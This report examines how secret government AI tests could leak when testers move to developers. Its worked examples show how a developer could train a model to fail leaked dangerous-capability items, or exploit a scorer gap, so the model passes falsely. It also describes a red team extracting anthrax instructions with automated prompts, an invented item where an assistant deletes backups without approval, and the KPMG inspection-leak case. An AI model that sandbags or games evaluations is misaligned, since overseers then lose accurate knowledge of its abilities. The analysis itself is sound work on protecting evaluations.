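# Keeping secret government AI tests secret when the staff who know them change jobs

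## Secret government AI tests and the people who know them

Several governments test advanced AI models around the time of their release. They look for abilities and tendencies that could cause serious harm, such as giving useful advice on a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or being ready to act outside instructions. A *test body* is a public institution, or an organisation acting for one, that holds and runs such tests. A *developer* is a company that builds the models. Test bodies keep much of the content of their tests secret, above all from developers. Some of that content is in files, which a test body can secure, but the rest is in the memories of the people who wrote and ran the tests. Those people are free to resign, and developers hire for their skills at much higher pay.

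### What a secret test contains

A test consists of items, each of which is a question or task with its scoring rule. In one invented item, the model plays an office assistant with access to a firm's file server and is told to free up storage space before Monday. The quickest way is to delete a folder of old backups. A careful assistant would find a note in another folder asking staff not to remove backups without the finance manager's approval. The model passes if it asks first or finds the space elsewhere, and fails if it deletes the backups without asking.

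The test item about backups matters mainly as a sample of thousands of situations in which a shortcut overrides somebody's authority. If the developer learns of the item, its engineers can write a few hundred variations on backups and finance managers and train the model until it always asks first. The model will then pass, but the test body still won't know whether it would ask before cancelling a supplier's contract or switching off an alarm, and will have lost one way of finding out.

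A developer that knows the questions could also train a model to score lower on tests where a high score is a bad sign. In a description of its methods, the UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) reported that language models' accuracy on a set of 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. A developer that had those questions could train a model to get them wrong while keeping the rest of its microbiology knowledge. The institute keeps details of its methodology confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed".

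But keeping test items secret also prevents outsiders from checking whether a scoring rule is sensible or an item is wrong. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guidance document, asks evaluators to document their metrics, datasets and protocols openly, but also to withhold details whose release would undermine the validity of the evaluation. The British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, partly addresses the problem by publishing many of its software tools, including a testing framework named Inspect, for anyone to use.

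Some tests are lists of questions. A test body with a large stock of such items (its *item bank*) can draw a particular set for each test (a *form*), and a leak is easiest to picture in this arrangement. An item can also be a whole simulated environment. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, from May 2026, describes a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. In red-teaming, where experts attack a model's safeguards directly, there may be no fixed items. The same article describes four of the institute's staff trying to get anthrax instructions out of a chatbot. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. A red-teamer who leaves takes mostly *method knowledge*, an understanding of how a test is built, scored and interpreted that does not depend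 on remembering any particular item.

Test bodies also legitimately share a good deal with developers. Xander Davies, who leads that red team, told The New York Times that his group reports the vulnerabilities it finds and that the companies then try to fix them. Testers therefore handle both secret and shared information in their ordinary work, which makes it harder to determine what they may discuss after they leave.

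### The three main test bodies

The British institute has the most testers. The government launched it in November 2023 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and gave it no legal power over developers. In 2024 the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, wrote that it was not a regulator and was not responsible for the release decisions of the companies whose systems it evaluated. Its status has not changed. When a parliamentary question in October 2025 raised the possibility of binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, committed to none, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). A House of Commons committee has since listed the lack of any statutory power to access models among ten critical weaknesses in British safeguards. It wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, to hold the enforcement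 powers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

Access therefore depends on voluntary agreements, and in the autumn of 2026 these looked shaky. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The institute wrote in September that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that testing of the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, was under way.

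The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The New York Times put its entire workforce at roughly 100, which doesn't quite match, but about 100 technical staff is a reasonable estimate. That number will probably grow, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports a further £120 million in the government's October 2026 budget plans. The institute publishes selected results and withholds proprietary, sensitive and national security material. It shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

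The American AI testing body began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and now appears on its website as CAISSI. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the new initials stand for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The center reports to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Leading companies voluntarily bring it their models before release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that neither developers nor the rest of the federal government has a legal duty to listen to it.

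CAISI can still get deep access to AI models. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that CAISI had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and had completed more than 40 evaluations in total, some on unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

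CAISSI's careers page gives no headcount. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI, which suggests that CAISSI has a few dozen people at most, though that is an inference from two rough figures. CAISSI's regular budget is $10 million a year. In September 2026, none of the six teams on its careers page was hiring.

CAISSI now withholds nearly everything. According to Transformer, the administration stopped it in June 2026 from publishing its assessments of models, and the Associated Press found in November that it had still not resumed. Protecting the tests hardly requires this, since a test body can publish scores without revealing the questions. Control of the centre is also shifting towards the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that three of the centre's senior officials will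 move there, and two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. These arrangements may allow more people to ask to see test material.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of the three with legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand technical documents from the makers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also interview company staff and bar a firm from the European market, according to the Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The usual first step is a binding request for information, and the Office sent its first on 29 August. Mondaq's *The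 European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes an evaluation by the Office itself as the next step if the answers are inadequate.

The staff enforcing the EU AI Act is small for the job. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish news report from Dagens PS, gives a total of about 145 employees, with an estimated 35 working on the most powerful models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 people in the evaluation unit. The Associated Press reported an additional 38 people for monitoring companies. It is unclear how far these figures overlap or how many of the people are technical. The Commission has not named the companies that received its first requests on safety and security. There is little public record so far of what it would withhold about an evaluation of its own.

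If a departing employee leaks a test form, the British and American bodies need the developer's consent to test again with a form nobody outside has seen, while the AI Office has the legal power to require a new test.

### Who has moved, and in what role

People who study regulators call the movement of staff between public bodies and the firms they oversee the *revolving door*. With AI tests, each person's former job matters, because a researcher who worked on evaluations leaves with very different knowledge from a minister's adviser. There is no suggestion of wrongdoing in any of the moves below.

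Movement into the test bodies is easy to document because they advertise their hires. Geoffrey Irving, on the technical side, came to the British institute from Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, works on both technology and policy, as the institute's chief technology officer and an adviser to the prime minister on AI. In the US, Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions, heads AI safety at CAISI, according to Transformer. Below the senior ranks, Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, describes technical staff at the British institute who came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, many of whom took pay cuts.

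Irving is also the best-documented departure. He writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he joined as a research director, became chief scientist, and by the end was dividing most of his time among most of the institute's research teams. He advised on subjects ranging from the statistics of evaluations to forecasts of AI progress. He is leaving for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit that will do alignment research, and he will stay on at the institute as an adviser. He does not discuss which test items, if any, he saw. Test bodies worry about staff moving to AI developers, and a nonprofit of this kind is not a developer. His case does show that a person can work elsewhere and still advise the institute.

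The rapid turnover at the top of the American centre was among managers. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department switched to Chris Fall while Burns was still going through onboarding. Transformer reported that the White House removed Burns four days into the job. On either account, he is unlikely to have learned much of an item bank. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported on 21 July that he had resigned after three months, with no reason given. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director (Financial Express, *Who is Arvind Raman?*).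 Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, but a director can learn such results without ever seeing a test item.

Two British figures had roles even further removed from the tests. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and told The New York Times that he sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, who has since moved to Anthropic, was the prime minister's policy adviser on AI.

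Nobody in this list went from running government tests to working for a developer, but others may have. Newspapers follow directors and chief scientists, while an engineer who wrote test items and then joined a developer might leave no trace beyond an updated online profile. Neither the British institute nor CAISSI gives figures on its introductory web pages for where its former staff go.

The way these bodies recruit makes such moves likely. The British institute pays at most £145,000 a year to everyone except senior leaders. The AI Security Institute's July 2026 job advertisement, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, divided that top salary into a base of £74,605 and a technical allowance of £70,395, with an employer's pension contribution of 28.97% on the base alone. Some staff who had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies described their time in government to The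 New York Times as a "tour of duty". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also told a House committee that CAISI should attract talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In Brussels, rigid salary scales slow recruitment, according to Dagens PS.

A test body that recruits people for a tour of duty has, in effect, planned for most of its testers to leave within a few years, and developers are the employers with the most use for them. The low pay also makes it harder to ask recruits to accept limits on their next job. Some staff may never have left their old employer, since the British institute's advertisements mention secondments, in which a person works for one organisation while still employed by another.

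### No confirmed leak, and how little that proves

There is no publicly confirmed case of a former employee of a government AI test body passing test content to a developer. This is only mildly reassuring, because the public record would look much the same if there had been a few leaks.

The people involved in a leak would have reason not to report it, because the leaver would be admitting to a breach of contract or worse, and the developer would be admitting that its scores were false. The test body might not know about the leak. It would show up as a model doing unexpectedly well, which happens often: the legitimate gain on those 101 microbiology questions was 55 percentage points in two years. A colleague who suspected a leak would be working under what Mint describes as strict non-disclosure agreements (contracts that forbid a person to reveal or use specified information). Outsiders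 cannot look for odd scores in assessments that CAISSI no longer publishes.

Because the number of leavers is small, hearing of no leaks is also weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that forty people who know test items have left the test bodies, that each had a 5% chance of passing something on, and that any leak has a 5% chance of becoming public. There would then have been about two leaks. Each leaver would have a 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, chance of producing a public case, so the chance of hearing about no case at all would be 0.9975 to the fortieth power, or roughly 90%. If no leaver ever leaked, it would be 100%. Someone who began with even odds between these two scenarios should, after hearing of no case, still put the chance of the one with leaks at about 47%.

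The result depends heavily on the assumption that only 5% of leaks come to light. If half did, the chance of hearing nothing from the same forty leavers would fall to about 36%, and the same person's estimate should drop to about 27%. The Associated Press mentions a tool that lets tech workers confidentially report illegal conduct to the European authorities, and this might increase the share of leaks that come to light.

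## What a leaver can pass on, and how far it can move a score

When a tester resigns, the test body has to decide which items it can still trust. For this it needs an *exposure record*, a log of who has seen which items, thresholds and scoring rules, and when. Asking the leaver is not enough, because people forget what they have seen and may have reasons to play it down.

### Drawing up an exposure record

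A log of who opened the item files misses much of what a leaver could pass on. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that an evaluator may need to hide its methods and metrics from a developer as well as its test data, since a developer that knows them can undermine the test without seeing any item. The record therefore needs separate entries for items, scoring rules, pass limits and methods.

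These invented entries cover one tester at a body whose current form has 100 items.

| Material | Contact | Dates | Still in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1–45 | Wrote them | March–June 2026 | Yes |
| Items 46–80 | Read transcripts of models attempting them | July 2026 | Yes |
| Scoring rules for items 1–45 | Wrote them | June 2026 | Yes |
| Pass limit of 20% | Attended the meeting that set it | May 2026 | Yes |
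| Items 101–130 | Reviewed them | January 2026 | No |

The contact column matters because someone who spent three weeks building a simulated network will remember far more of it than someone who skimmed a description. Transcripts belong in the record because a model's attempt at a task usually reveals the task, so anyone who reads transcripts from the private part of a test has seen those items. NIST encourages evaluators to share transcripts, or data on a representative subset of tasks, so that outsiders can spot problems while the rest of the test stays private.

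Software can fill in most of the record's entries about files, but someone has to write down who attended meetings. They should do this as the work happens, because a record that managers reconstruct after a resignation depends on the leaver's memory and goodwill. The record should list item numbers rather than the items themselves, and few people should be able to read it, because it would show a recruiter whom to hire.

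The record shows the most that a person can pass on. This tester has seen 80 of the 100 current items. A year later they may remember only 20 of them well, but the test body cannot know which 20, so the cautious assumption is that the leaver remembers all 80.

If several leavers join the same developer, the test body should count the items that at least one of them has seen. Three people who each saw a random 30 of the 100 items have together seen about 66 of them (1 − 0.7³ = 0.657). If they all saw the same 30, the total is 30.

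### Four kinds of knowledge

The test items a leaver remembers are the easiest information for a developer to use. Its engineers can write up a task from the leaver's description, get a strong model to produce good answers, and train their own model on the result. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers for a smaller model. A remembered item is useful for as long as the test body keeps using it.

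A test body can sometimes prove that a model was trained on an item if the developer copied the item closely. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers let four models keep writing after they had answered a test question. One, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out the test's next questions and answers, including a typo ("examble") in the original. An item that a leaver described from memory would probably leave no such trace. A drop in score on reworded items is weaker evidence, because *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models' sensitivity to wording can produce results that look like training on the test.

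Even solid proof that the model had trained on the item would not show who supplied it. If a test body sends its items to a model on the developer's computers, the developer can in principle record them. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) recommend treating a test as leaked once anyone has sent it to a model over a network. Their paper, *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, draws on years of running machine-learning contests on the Kaggle platform.

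That route has a technical remedy. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside a secure enclave, a computer whose hardware encrypts the data it is processing, so that the developer could not read the questions. Testers could still remember the questions, but a later leak would be easier to trace to a person because it could not have come from the developer's logs.

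A developer can exploit knowledge of scoring rules differently from knowledge of test items. NIST similarly distinguishes between models that cheat by finding information that reveals the solution and models that cheat by exploiting a gap in the automated scoring. In the invented item about deleting backups, suppose the scorer checks only that the model messaged the finance manager before deleting any files. A developer that knew this could train the model to send the message and then delete the backups without waiting for a reply. This knowledge can remain useful after the item is retired if the test body uses the same scorer elsewhere.

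Arbitrary scoring rules are also the easiest kind of leaked knowledge to detect. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when researchers asked the model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for harmonising a melody in the style of Bach, it gave four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden scoring code. In ordinary attempts at 63 tasks from the same test, it stated apparent hidden rules on nine, while its predecessor did so on one. An automated judge counted these cases, so a few may be mistakes, but a model is unlikely to guess four vocal ranges correctly.

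Pass thresholds are harder to protect, and leaks of them are nearly impossible to trace. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on a threshold when designing the test and not debating it during the evaluation. That is sensible, since a test body could otherwise move the threshold after seeing the score, but it also means that the same threshold may apply to successive forms of the test. A developer that knows the threshold is 20% can aim for 15%, which looks less odd than a capable model scoring zero. A model tested honestly might also score 15%, so the score would not show that the threshold had leaked.

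A developer that knows a test's methods can write its own tasks in the same style and train on them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" for cases where the test's own examples enter the training data. Even a general description of the test can help. In a Kaggle competition on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that gave summary statistics and a graph of the hidden test data. Sculley and colleagues report that the teams used it to their advantage.

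Knowledge of the test methods stays useful until the test body changes how it tests, which could take years. Proving that a developer used this knowledge is nearly impossible, because the developer could have learned the same things from published tools such as Inspect or from being tested before.

Finally, a leaver takes general professional skills, such as designing an experiment, writing reliable code, or judging whether an answer about microbiology is correct. A developer can use these skills to build better internal tests, which is good. The skills last for a career, nobody can be asked to forget them, and using them in a new job isn't misuse.

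There is no sharp line between skill and method knowledge, but a rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether a competent tester who had never worked at the test body would know the thing. Any competent tester knows that repeated attempts give a more reliable score, so that is skill, but an outsider wouldn't know that a particular test body makes five attempts at each task and counts only the best one, so that is method knowledge.

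### The arithmetic of a false pass

The *leaked share*, f, is the fraction of a form's items that the developer knows in advance. The other quantity to pin down is the model's true rate. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all the similar questions that someone could have asked. The true rate here is the second of these, for a model that has had no special preparation. If a developer trains on the leaked items, the score becomes:

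observed rate = (1 − f) × true rate + f × rate on leaked items

*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) notes that a high score on a dangerous-capability test can lead to extra scrutiny and restrictions on release. A developer that cheats on such a test would therefore train its model to fail the leaked items.

Suppose a form has 100 items, and the test body treats a model as dangerous if it completes more than 20% of them. The model can actually complete 40% of such tasks. The tester in the table above joins the developer and recalls all 80 items, and the developer trains the model until it completes only 5% of those. The 20 unleaked items then add 8 percentage points to the score (0.2 × 40%), and the 80 leaked items add 4 (0.8 × 5%). The model scores 12% and passes, although its true completion rate is twice the limit.

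If we treat the items as independent, the model's score with the leak would vary by about three points either side of 12% from run to run, so it would pass nearly every time. Without the leak, its score would centre on 40% and it would almost never pass.

The leaver doesn't need to remember 80 items. Rearranging the formula gives the leaked share at which the score falls to the limit:

f = (true rate − limit) / (true rate − rate on leaked items)

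With the same limit of 20%, and leaked items again trained down to 5%, the results are:

| True rate | Leaked share that brings the score down to 20% |
|---|---|
| 25% | 25% |
| 30% | 40% |
| 40% | 57% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 80% | 80% |

So a leak matters most for models slightly over the limit, where a leaver who can leak about a quarter of the form could change the verdict. The three colleagues who had each seen a random 30 items could together leak enough for the 40% model to pass. Drawing each form from a much larger item bank reduces the share of the form that any leaver can leak.

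### What the example assumes

The formula treats the leaked items as a fair sample of the form, but a leaver probably won't remember a fair sample. Suppose the model can complete exactly 40 of the 100 items. If the 80 recalled items include all 40, the model fails the other 20 anyway, and the observed rate is 4%. If the model can complete all 20 forgotten items, it scores 24% and the test body correctly stops it. The exposure record should therefore show which items a person saw, because a simple count could be badly misleading.

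The example also assumes that training can lower the rate on leaked items to 5% while leaving the underlying ability in place. This assumption has reasonable support. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports an argument that safety training often works as a "wrapper" that suppresses a behaviour without removing the underlying capability.

Older models also refused many requests that they had the knowledge to answer. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with only 10–15% of dangerous chemistry requests, against 50% for GPT-4o, although models almost never refused multiple-choice questions on the same material. But testers can see refusals, and developers often give them versions with reduced safeguards. To cheat, a developer would therefore have to train the model to fail in ways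 that looked like honest mistakes, which is harder.

The 12% figure also assumes that the rate on the 20 unleaked items stays at 40%. But training a model to fail some tasks may also make it worse at similar ones. *Hubble* (2025), a study of memorisation, tried three methods of making a language model forget selected book passages and biographies. All three also damaged its memory of similar material that it was supposed to keep. If the same happened here, the observed rate would fall below 12%, and the developer would pass more easily but might have a worse product to sell.

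This formula does not account for method knowledge. If a leaver remembers no items, the leaked share is zero and the formula predicts no change in the score. But a developer that knows how the tasks work can lower the model's score on the whole family of tasks, including items the test body has not yet written. Even a form made entirely of new items would then give a false pass if the test body built it the same way as before.

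Research on making models forget gives some idea of how little specific material this might take. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on WMDP, a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Using a small random part of the material that the model was meant to forget lowered its biology and cybersecurity scores about as much as using all of it. Removing dangerous knowledge is a legitimate safety measure, and if it works, the low score is accurate. The score is misleading if the model still has the ability and fails only on tasks that resemble the test.

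### Experiments with leaked test items

Nearly all the experimental evidence is about rising scores, because researchers worry mainly about public benchmarks getting into training data by accident. It still helps show how far a given amount of leaked material can move a score.

In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used pairs of 8-billion-parameter models in which one model had test questions planted in its training data. They drew 500-question tests from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, so that 30% of each test had leaked. One copy of each leaked question in the training data inflated the score by about 1.8 points, 16 copies inflated it by 6.4 points, and 64 or 256 copies inflated it by 13.1 points.

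Which questions leaked mattered as much as the dose. At the highest doses, leaking easy questions moved the score by half a point, since the model would have answered them correctly anyway, but leaking hard ones moved it by 29.2 points. Under the formula, leaking 30% of a test can move the score by at most 30 points, so almost every leaked hard question must have gone from wrong to right. A developer trying to lower a score would find the questions its model can already answer most useful.

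A model has to train on many more copies of a test to raise its score when it must write out full solutions. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models (34 to 344 million parameters) on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a test of 5,000 competition mathematics problems. Up to ten copies made little difference, but at around 100 the scores rose sharply. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. If that held for large models, a leaver's rough recollection of a test would be nearly useless to a developer.

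It doesn't seem to hold in general. Spiesberger and colleagues trained three more capable models on rewritten items, which are closer to what a leaver would supply. They split 250 reasoning puzzles from the MuSR benchmark in half and wrote four new versions of each puzzle in the first half, keeping the underlying logic. These 500 versions made up 5% of the 10,000 training examples. The table compares each model after ten passes through that data with the same model trained on clean data.

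| Model | Gain on puzzles with rewritten versions in training | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

Part of the gap for Olmo arose because the comparison model got worse during training. Even so, the gains on the unleaked half are large enough that the leaked-share formula underestimates the overall gain. For Qwen3-8B, half the test had leaked, so a 13.2-point gain on that half should have raised the overall score by 6.6 points, but the score rose by about 11.5. The model had learned something about how MuSR puzzles work that it could apply to puzzles it had never seen. The items a leaver remembers can therefore also give a developer some method knowledge, whether or not the leaver intended it.

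In a separate set of experiments on logic-grid puzzles, however, Spiesberger and colleagues found that rewritten versions barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered the score by more than eight points on both halves. *Hubble* planted paraphrased MMLU questions in a model's initial training data, and the model still could not answer the originals. The effect of rewording seems to depend on the task, the model and the stage of training, so a test body can't assume that a leaver's imprecise memory will protect its tests.

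A developer deliberately using a leaver's notes could choose when to add them, whereas accidentally leaked material can appear at any point in training. *Hubble* found that a model had forgotten planted material by the end of training if it appeared only in the first quarter, and that material planted in the last quarter was remembered best. The developer would therefore add the notes near the end.

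Test questions that appear only a few times in training data are also hard to detect. *Hubble* tested standard methods for telling whether a model had trained on a particular MMLU question. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the methods scored between 0.52 and 0.58 when the question had appeared once, and almost 1 when it had appeared 256 times. A developer could raise its score a lot by training on many copies, but would run a greater risk of being caught, at least if it used the exact wording and gave the test body enough access to check.

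None of these experiments tested the case that matters most here, in which a person describes test items months after last seeing them. The researchers worked from the actual test files, and even the rewritten items came from complete originals. The leaks were also large, covering 30% of a test or more, whereas a leaver might recall five items out of a hundred. By the formula, five leaked items can move a score by at most five points. The MuSR results suggest that they could also improve the model on the other ninety-five, but nobody has measured by how much.

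The models were far smaller than those governments worry about, and the tests were mostly short questions and puzzles. A 32-step attack on a simulated network may be harder to reconstruct from memory than a logic puzzle, or easier, since a leaver needs to remember only the few steps where models usually get stuck. In all the contamination experiments, researchers trained models to succeed on the leaked items, but a developer facing a dangerous-capability test would want its model to fail.

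A test body could fill much of this gap itself. It could ask staff to write down what they remember of a retired test form three months after they last worked on it. It could then train an open model to fail those reconstructed tasks and measure how far the model's score falls on the original items and on new ones of the same kind.

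## Two cases in which regulators' secrets reached the firms they examined

No public record shows a tester taking secret test items to a developer, but two American cases from finance show in detail how similar secrets leaked. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the regulator that inspects its audits, and learned in advance which audits the regulator would look at. The investment bank Goldman Sachs hired a former examiner from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and a friend who still worked at the New York Fed sent him confidential documents.

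### How KPMG got the inspection list

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects a selection of KPMG's audits every year. It uses a confidential analysis to choose the audits, then tells the firm which ones it chose. A firm that knew the selection early could improve those audits and neglect the rest, so the PCAOB keeps both the list and its selection method secret.

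The main account of the case is the *Order Instituting Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2019) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator. According to the order, in which KPMG admitted the facts, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 (46%) of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected in 2013, up from 34% the year before.

KPMG made better results a priority. As one step, it recruited Brian Sweet, a PCAOB associate director who had helped inspect the firm's audits. In its *Order Instituting Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2018), which charged five other people in the case, the SEC alleged that KPMG's vice chair of audit had called recruiting Sweet a "top priority".

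In April 2015, shortly before he left the PCAOB, Sweet copied confidential inspection files from an internal database to his office computer. On his last day he moved them, along with everything else on that computer, to a personal hard drive. He also took paper documents and kept others he already had at home. He now had the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect in 2015, the areas inspectors would focus on in each, the criteria for choosing audits, and the inspectors' guides and manuals.

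KPMG's partners began asking Sweet about inspections on his first day, 4 May. By Sweet's account, David Middendorf, who ran audit quality for the firm nationally, asked over lunch whether the PCAOB would inspect a particular bank. Sweet indicated that it would. He testified that Middendorf told him the next day to "remember where [your] paycheck came from". A few days later Thomas Whittle, Sweet's direct boss, asked for the full list of that year's inspections. The PCAOB had told KPMG about fewer than half of them by then. Whittle forwarded the list to Middendorf and added that they would "not be broadcasting this".

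The 2015 list helped KPMG less than it might have, because the firm had already locked the files of all but two of the audits against editing. The SEC found no sign that anyone had changed them. But Sweet told the partners in charge of certain audits why the PCAOB had chosen those audits, so that the partners could prepare better answers for the inspectors. He also gave the selection criteria to a consultant KPMG had hired to predict the following year's list. In April 2016 he sent a colleague the PCAOB's criticisms of another firm's audit of a Spanish bank, to help KPMG win the audit of a different Spanish bank.

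### Help from inside the PCAOB

Sweet's list was out of date within a year, and newer information had to come from people who still worked at the PCAOB. His friend Cynthia Holder was an inspections leader there, and he was pressing KPMG to hire her. On 12 May 2015, in his second week at the firm, he asked her for a confidential document he had written about KPMG's audits. She sent it the same day. About two weeks later, according to the 2018 charges, she told the PCAOB's ethics group that she had recused herself from all KPMG work because she wanted a job at the firm. On 17 June she told Sweet that the PCAOB had cancelled one of its planned inspections. KPMG offered her a job in July and she started in August.

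Jeffrey Wada, another inspections leader, had once worked on KPMG inspections but now inspected a different firm. In early March 2016 he was angry to learn that he had missed a promotion. The SEC alleged in 2018 that he then opened the list of that year's KPMG inspections in an internal database, though he no longer had a work reason to. On 28 March he phoned Holder and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients (12, according to the 2018 charges). Holder told Sweet, who immediately told Middendorf, Whittle and a third partner, David Britt.

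These names were much more useful to KPMG than the 2015 list because the audit files were still open. Audit teams had 45 days after issuing a report to assemble the final file. This time was meant for paperwork, since the auditing standard required teams to finish the audit itself before issuing the report.

Seven of the banks on Wada's list were in a KPMG programme that monitored how its auditors checked banks' allowances for bad loans, a subject on which the PCAOB had often criticised the firm. Over the next few weeks Sweet, Holder and others went through the files of those seven banks and proposed revisions, and the audit teams decided which to adopt. To hide the purpose of the review, Britt wrote to the partners in charge of all 35 banks in the programme as though it were routine.

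In its 2016 inspections, the PCAOB did not criticize how KPMG had audited the general allowance for bad loans. It considered two of the audits whose files Sweet had reviewed so good that it wanted to understand what KPMG had done right. The results had improved so much that Whittle worried the deficiencies might return the next year if KPMG couldn't get the list again, and that the firm would struggle to explain why.

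After KPMG reported the leak, the PCAOB inspected ten other bank audits to replace the ones KPMG had known about. It found that six of them had deficiencies in the auditing of the allowance.

This contrast is the best evidence of how much the list helped, but it isn't a controlled experiment. The replacement banks may have been harder to audit, and inspectors who knew about the cheating may have looked harder. The "general" allowance may also be a narrower category than the one the SEC used for the replacement banks.

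Ten audits is also a small sample. If 60% of KPMG's bank audits had such problems, and the PCAOB inspected all seven banks whose files KPMG had reviewed, the chance that it would have found no problems without the revisions was about one in 600 (0.4 to the seventh power). If the true rate was 30%, which could occasionally produce six deficient audits out of ten, the chance was about one in twelve. The revisions probably explain most of the improvement, but the figures alone don't prove it.

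KPMG also managed this with only part of the list. According to the SEC, the PCAOB planned to inspect 46 KPMG audits in 2015 and 47 in 2017. If the number in 2016 was similar, the 13 names Wada leaked were about 28% of the list. KPMG concentrated on the seven of those audits where it most feared criticism.

### How the scheme ended

In early January 2017 Wada gave Holder a preliminary list for the new year. On 10 January, according to the 2018 charges, he sent her his CV with a note saying he was trying to sell himself to KPMG. In early February he phoned again and read out 47 stock-market ticker symbols, which Holder understood to be the final list. He also gave her the inspectors' focus areas for the banks and the PCAOB's list of KPMG partners with poor performance evaluations. KPMG's auditors could still act on the list of 47 because they had not yet finished those audits. When Sweet questioned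 what to do with the information, Middendorf replied that it was "too good not to use".

Whittle told Sweet to warn certain partners, but to be careful how he put it. One partner he warned suspected that the firm had confidential PCAOB information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB and began an investigation. The SEC alleged that Sweet and Holder then agreed to tell investigators that the ticker symbols had arrived in an anonymous letter, and that Holder deleted her text messages with Wada before handing over her phone.

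In January 2018 the SEC charged Sweet, Holder, Wada, Middendorf, Whittle and Britt. In the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018), one of its enforcement directors described the conduct as "literally stealing the exam". Sweet settled and accepted a bar on practising before the SEC as an accountant. Prosecutors also charged all six with crimes, but courts later reversed some of the convictions. Whittle settled with the SEC three years later, and the resulting *Order Making Findings and Imposing Remedial Sanctions and a Cease-and-Desist Order* (2021) repeats the account of the revised files and the improved results.

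KPMG itself paid $50 million in 2019 to settle both the leak case and a separate scandal in which its auditors shared answers to internal training exams, so the sum doesn't show what the leak alone cost the firm. The settlement required KPMG to hire an independent consultant and give every auditor at least 12 hours of ethics training a year for at least three years.

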